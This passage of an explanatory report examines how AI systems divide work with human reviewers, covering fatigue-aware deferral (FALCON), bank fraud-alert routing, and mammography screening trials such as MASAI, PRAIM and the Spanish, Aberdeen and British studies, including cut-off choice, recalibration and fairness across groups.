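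The order in which alerts arrive can hide this problem. At nine in the morning, an alert arrives that the predictor has a 20% chance of getting wrong. A fresh analyst has a 10% chance of error, so review looks worthwhile. But if 15 alerts that are more valuable to review arrive later, the last of them will be the analyst's 16th, with an error rate of 25%. The extra review adds 0.25 expected errors by the analyst and removes only 0.20 by the predictor. In this example, the router should compare the predictor's error rate with the analyst's error rate on the last alert of the day.

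Time pressure works differently because it affects every alert in the shift. Suppose an analyst who reads 20 alerts has a 10% chance of error on each, but adding a 21st leaves less time for each and raises the chance to 11%. Suppose also that the predictor has a 30% chance of error on the 21st alert. Giving that alert to the analyst reduces the expected errors on it by 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19, but adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 expected errors across the other 20. Total expected errors rise from 2.30 to 2.31, so the predictor should keep the alert.

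There is little direct evidence of how large these effects are in routing systems. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* cites a 1997 study by Cowley and Gale in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, however, monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled with no change in reading speed or patient deaths. Reading errors could still have increased without a measurable change in deaths, and the radiologists also had the AI's help.

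### FALCON

The same paper on fatigue introduces FALCON, a router that accounts for the work a reviewer has already done. Its inputs are the case, x, and the reviewer's workload, ρ, which is the number of cases that person has decided in the session. ρ increases by 1 when the router defers a case to the reviewer and stays the same when the predictor decides it. The workload resets to zero for the next session, as if the reviewer had rested.

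The reviewer's accuracy, w, first rises and then falls. Over a session of L cases, it follows

w(ρ) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (ρ/ρ_peak)² until the workload reaches ρ_peak, and

w(ρ) = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + exp(k · (ρ − ρ_mid))) after that.

Here ρ_peak and ρ_mid are fixed fractions of L, and k controls how steeply accuracy falls. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first five reviews. It then falls to about 85% after 38 reviews and 73% after 60, and levels off at 70%.

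Because a deferral now affects the reviewer's accuracy on later cases, the researchers trained the router by reinforcement learning. Over many simulated sessions, the router receives a reward of 1 for each correct final decision and becomes more likely to make choices that lead to rewards. The adjustable penalties described earlier keep the workload between a lower and an upper limit. Each session uses a new, randomly drawn accuracy curve, so the router learns to work with many kinds of reviewer.

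The researchers also built a benchmark, FA-L2D, from four image datasets. They compared FALCON with four methods that assume fixed accuracy. The table gives accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. In the last three rows, the routers were not trained specifically for the kind of fatigue tested.

| Test | FALCON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Chaoyang colon tissue | 84.1% | 83.2% |
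| Flickr photographs, sorted by emotion | 64.4% | 63.3% |
| MiceBone collagen fibres | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, reviewers barely tire | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-100, normal fatigue | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rapid fatigue | 71.7% | 67.5% |

Every reviewer in these tests was simulated, even when the researchers used a curve based on the mammography data. FALCON again did best in that test. The curve assumes that every case is equally tiring and that reviewers do not recover during a session. A router that sends people only difficult cases could tire them faster than the curve predicts.

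The simulation also makes it hard to credit FALCON's lead to its handling of fatigue. A simulated reviewer's chance of being right depends only on how many cases the reviewer has decided, not on which ones. If two routers each send the same reviewer 40 of the 100 cases in a session, the expected number of correct human answers is the same, whichever cases they send and whenever they send them. At equal coverage, FALCON's advantage must therefore come mostly from better choices about which cases to leave to the predictor. FALCON was also ahead when reviewers barely tired.

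Fatigue matters more for deciding how many cases to send. In simulations, sharing the work was better than leaving it all to people or all to the model when reviewers tired, but no division of the work was better than the best single decision-maker when reviewers stayed accurate throughout. The workload limits largely fix the number of reviews, so even someone who knows the accuracy curve has to choose those limits well.

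### Learning the real curve

The bank cannot learn from ordinary records how workload affects its analysts' accuracy, because busy days differ from quiet ones in other ways. A wave of fraud may bring more alerts and harder ones, so analysts would make more mistakes even if they never tired. A router that sends the hardest alerts in the afternoon would also make analysts look tired then, even if they were not.

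The bank would need to vary the work at random. It could shuffle the order of alerts that can wait and show the model's prediction on only some alerts. It could also give some analysts 15 alerts and others 25, because it can't measure accuracy on the 25th alert if every analyst always reads 20. For each decision, it would record the analyst, the number of alerts already read, the time spent, the time since the last break, the recent share of fraud and the information on the screen.

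It also needs true answers, including for alerts that analysts wrongly clear. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known answers into normal work, as they did in their experiment. Suppose each of the bank's ten analysts reads one such alert in each half of the shift. The bank would then need about 690 known alerts in each half, or 69 working days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% between the halves. If the bank eventually learned the truth about every reviewed alert, seven days of reviews would be enough.

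The inserted alerts should contain about the same share of fraud as the rest. Adding 20 known frauds a day to a stream that contained only two would make fraud much more common, and the analysts might then miss less of it than usual.

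## What trials and working systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from old records, simulated reviewers and short experiments, which cannot show how well routing works in a busy clinic or bank. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI support for doctors and found the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In the colonoscopy trials, a doctor examined every patient and the AI only pointed out possible growths, so those trials did not test routing. In breast screening, researchers have used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read each X-ray.

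### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is about one cancer for every 2,300 second readings, so a screening service could drop most of them and miss few additional cancers if it knew which ones to keep.

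The Swedish MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues describe, tested one way of deciding how many radiologists should read each mammogram. A computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each image a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

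The radiologists in the AI group saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the image unaided and then saw marks on the areas the AI flagged as suspicious. They knew which group they were reading for, but chose it by rolling a die before each session.

At least one radiologist read every image, so the AI never decided a case alone. The trial is therefore closer to Raghu and colleagues' problem of how much human effort to give each case than to the bank's.

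The table combines results for all participants from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

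| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that one radiologist doing 50 readings an hour would have spent 4.6 fewer months on the first 80,000 women.

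The main question was whether fewer readings would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval is within the 20% limit, but the reduction could be due to chance.

The groups were assigned at random, so they should have had about the same number of cancers. But by the end of follow-up, doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers were lower by only 11. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have appeared at a later screening, some might never have caused harm, and others may be due to chance. The 80.5% in the table includes all 65 as successes.

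Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never spread, but Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

An earlier analysis of the first 40,000 women in the AI group shows where the cancers were.

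| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Second readings went to 7% of the women, who had 85% of the cancers found at screening. This explains how the service could safely drop so many second readings, but not why it found more cancers than before. Dropping readings should not improve detection unless shorter lists make radiologists more careful, so the extra detections more likely came from the scores and marks that the radiologists saw.

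Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to look harder at an image if they knew that cancer was common among images with the same score, and to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images. They hoped to benefit from the low-prevalence effect in this way. Because the trial changed the number of readers and the information on the screen at the same time, its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

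### What a randomised comparison adds

Researchers can also run an AI system on old mammograms and compare its answers with what radiologists decided at the time. This is cheaper, but the records do not show what the radiologists would have decided if they had known the AI's opinion. When the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, the records also lack the further tests that would have shown whether she had cancer.

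Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI on records of 115,973 women from five British screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. But it located the exact tumour in only 58% of those cases, and a radiologist who looked at the wrong spot might have dismissed the warning.

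Radiologists do dismiss most such warnings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in Aberdeen in which radiologists saw the AI's opinion only after the usual two readings. Of 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the radiologists had cleared. Radiologists reviewed these cases and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. The usual readings had already found 106 cancers. A study of old records that treated every flag as a recall would have predicted about 24 times as many extra recalls.

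A live study without random assignment can also mislead, as the German PRAIM study shows. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use AI software. The software labelled 57% of the images as clearly normal. It also showed a warning if a radiologist cleared an image that the AI rated as highly suspicious.

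Some radiologists used the AI software to work quickly through the images labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give more weight to the kinds of case that radiologists read both with and without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
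| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The AI group had more recalls in the raw figures but slightly fewer after the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other adjustments. The conclusion about recalls still depends on having adjusted for the right things, a problem that MASAI's random assignment avoids.

The increase in cancers detected in PRAIM also calls for caution. After adjustment, 0.6 of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000 were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The study did not yet have results for interval cancers.

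The warnings themselves seem to have helped. Radiologists saw one on 2,233 mammograms and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers on images that the AI had labelled normal.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

A Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot comes closest to the bank's system, in which the model decides most alerts alone. The study used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. Images that the AI classed as low risk counted as normal and no human read them, while two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

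Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% compared with ordinary double reading. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, so about seven more women had to return for tests for each additional cancer found. Both rates rose with ordinary mammograms but changed little with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles.

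The AI's support may have helped radiologists find more cancers in the images they read, while cancers in the unread images were missed. An increase in detections therefore does not prove that the unread images were safe to skip, and any cancers missed in them can be found only through later diagnoses.

MASAI gives a rough idea of the risk of leaving some images unread. If nobody had read the images with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists would have avoided about two-thirds of their remaining readings and missed six of the 244 cancers they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that in Germany, if nobody had read the images labelled normal, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Their calculation assumes that radiologists would read the other images exactly as they did in the study.

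#### Choosing the cut-off

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, studied how a service could decide how many images to leave unread. They used 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre, including those of 864 women who had cancer. They scored the images with an open-source model called Mirai and worked out what would have happened if nobody had read those with scores at or below a cut-off.

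Radiologists had already missed some of the cancers in the unread group, so those would not be extra misses. Radiologists might also find more cancers in the images they still read, since they would have fewer to read and cancer would be more common among them. The last two columns of the table assume that they would find 10% or 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those images. A negative number means fewer missed cancers overall.

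| Cut-off | Images nobody reads | Cancers among them | Of these, radiologists had caught | Extra misses, assuming 10% | Extra misses, assuming 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 | −13 | −42 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 17 | −9 |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 134 | 121 |

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a service could leave 36% of images unread without missing more cancers overall. That estimate depends entirely on the 30% figure, which they chose as an illustration. If it were 10%, the service could leave only about 21% unread. A trial like MASAI could measure the actual value.

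The table also gives the shadow price of a radiologist's time, measured in cancers caught per reading. Moving the cut-off from 0.02 to 0.05 saves 29,840 readings but misses 28 cancers that radiologists had caught, or one for every 1,070 readings saved. From 0.05 to 0.10, the rate is one for every 510, and from 0.10 to 0.20, it is one for every 320. A service that could read only a quarter of its images would therefore gain much more from an extra radiologist than one that could read nearly all of them.

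The cut-off of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard statistical rule that maximises the sum of two rates: the share of cancers that the AI keeps for review and the share of healthy women it rules out. The sample had 131 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so maximising this sum means leaving one more cancer unread whenever that avoids more than 131 readings of healthy women. This threshold reflects only how rare cancer is, and a screening service might weigh a missed cancer quite differently.

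Leaving images unread also prevents false alarms. At the 0.20 cut-off, 5,803 of the 9,176 healthy women whom the radiologists recalled would have avoided the recall.

### Fixed cut-offs in daily use

All these systems used fixed cut-offs. None gave radiologists a daily quota or adjusted the routing to a backlog, so the amount of human work depended on the scores of the women screened. In MASAI, the makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of images would get each score, but only 7% got a 10, so radiologists had fewer second readings than expected from the scale.

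In London, by contrast, the AI would have recalled too many women. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care, using cut-offs chosen on mammograms from about seven years earlier. At one screening service, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

After about two weeks the researchers reset the cut-offs. The AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still above the human rate of 4.7% at both services. But the AI separated images with and without cancer about as well as it had on the old data. Only the cut-off was wrong, so a quota based on the AI's ranking would have kept the workload steady.

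New equipment can cause such a shift. In the British records, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of women imaged on an older model.

Updating the AI can also change how many cancers a cut-off catches. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. A service that updates its software would need to check how many second readings the new scores require.

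Recalibrating is not always practical. In Aberdeen, the AI's maker recommended it before the study began, but de Vries and colleagues lacked the time and the approvals. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. It also could not read 10.4% of the mammograms because they fell outside its intended use. A service needs enough radiologists to read such cases, however well the AI handles the rest.

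#### Work that moves to other people

Replacing a human reader with AI can create more work for arbitrators, who settle disagreements between readers. When Kelly and colleagues used the old British records to simulate replacing the second reader with AI, ordinary human readings fell by 46%, but readings by arbitrators rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32%.

Some British services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitration. If senior radiologists are the scarcest staff, this system could lengthen their queue while shortening everyone else's. The number of arbitrators per case also matters. The Aberdeen study's main design, which combined the extra check with a simulated second reader, reduced human readings by 31% with one arbitrator but only 19% with three.

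Some services now use AI routinely. According to de Vries and colleagues, AI-assisted reading in one Danish region reduced the reading workload by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, and found about one more cancer per 1,000 women. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening.

Long-term use may have effects that a trial of one screening round cannot detect. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which the share of unassisted examinations that found growths called adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors began using AI routinely. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall. If AI did weaken doctors' skills, a service would be least prepared when its software failed. In Aberdeen, a computer fault kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI.

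### What live studies have not tested

The screening systems route cases by risk rather than by how much a second reading would help. In MASAI, 28% of women in the highest-risk 1.2% had cancer, and radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in this group unless the alarm was obviously false. One radiologist would probably have caught most of these cancers. A second reading might help more on a less obvious image with a score of 9. To find out, researchers would have to assign second readings at random among women with similar scores.

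The same gap exists in criminal justice. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) distinguish a risk score, which predicts what happens without intervention, from a triage score, which also predicts what happens with it. They analysed a trial in Utah that randomly decided whether judges saw a risk score before setting bail. Judges agreed with the score's recommendation in 48% of cases when they saw the score and 42% when they did not. The judges still decided every case, so the trial tested advice rather than routing. As of January 2026, a randomised trial of a triage score was still being planned.

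The developers also did not train these predictors for a particular division of work. Transpara was trained on more than 200,000 examinations, including some on which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. Including those examinations may have helped it complement radiologists, but the training did not depend on how many cases radiologists would read.

The German system, from Vara, goes slightly further towards specialisation. One of its models is designed to miss as few cancers as possible and labels the normal images. Another is designed to raise few false alarms and triggers the warnings. Neither model accounts for which radiologists are available or where they make mistakes.

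There appears to be no published live trial of joint training under a limit on human review. The evidence for joint training comes from recorded answers and simulations, mostly without a tight limit on review.

None of the studies described here is a close equivalent of MASAI for the bank or the content platform, either. Lykouris and Weng support their backlog rule with theorems, and Alves and colleagues tested their quotas only in simulation. Cancer screening results may not carry over to either setting. Cancer is rare and the AI can confidently clear most women, whereas a bank's software removes the easy cases before an alert reaches the router.

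### Who gets a human reading

A single cut-off can give some groups more human attention than others. In MASAI, every woman had at least one reader, so groups could differ only in how often they got a second. Cancer becomes more common with age, so older women probably got a second reading more often. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show how second readings varied between ethnic groups.

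None of these studies appears to report what share of each ethnic or income group would get two readers, one or none. The closest evidence is from Kelly and colleagues, who compared the AI's accuracy with the first human reader's by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no notable disparities.

The evidence for that result is weak for some groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the percentage of cancers the AI found was 4.8 points lower than the first reader's. If this group had about 20 cancers, as the overall rate suggests, the difference would be one cancer. In one deprivation group of 2,192 women, the AI's percentage was 7 points higher, but the true difference could be from 10 points lower to 24 points higher.

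Kelly and colleagues also found that the AI tended to overestimate risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at scores outside the range they used for cut-offs. A service that set its cut-off at one of those scores would send more healthy women from these groups for further checks. In a system like the Spanish one, underestimating a group's risk would do more harm than overestimating it, because more of the group's cancers would be on images that nobody reads.

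The AI would have reduced recalls most among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison. It would have recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and it found at least as many cancers.

In Germany, the estimated increase in detection was 12% for women in their fifties and 23% for those in their sixties, but the margins of error are wide enough that the age groups may not differ. The increase was similar for women with dense and less dense breasts, at 19% and 17%. Two radiologists read every image in this system, so these figures are not evidence of how any group would fare without a human reader.

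Sánchez searched in English, Spanish and Portuguese and found no eligible study of AI-supported diagnosis from Latin America. A service in Latin America that borrowed a cut-off from elsewhere would need to check it on its own images before using it. In London, cut-offs based on mammograms from about seven years earlier were out of date.
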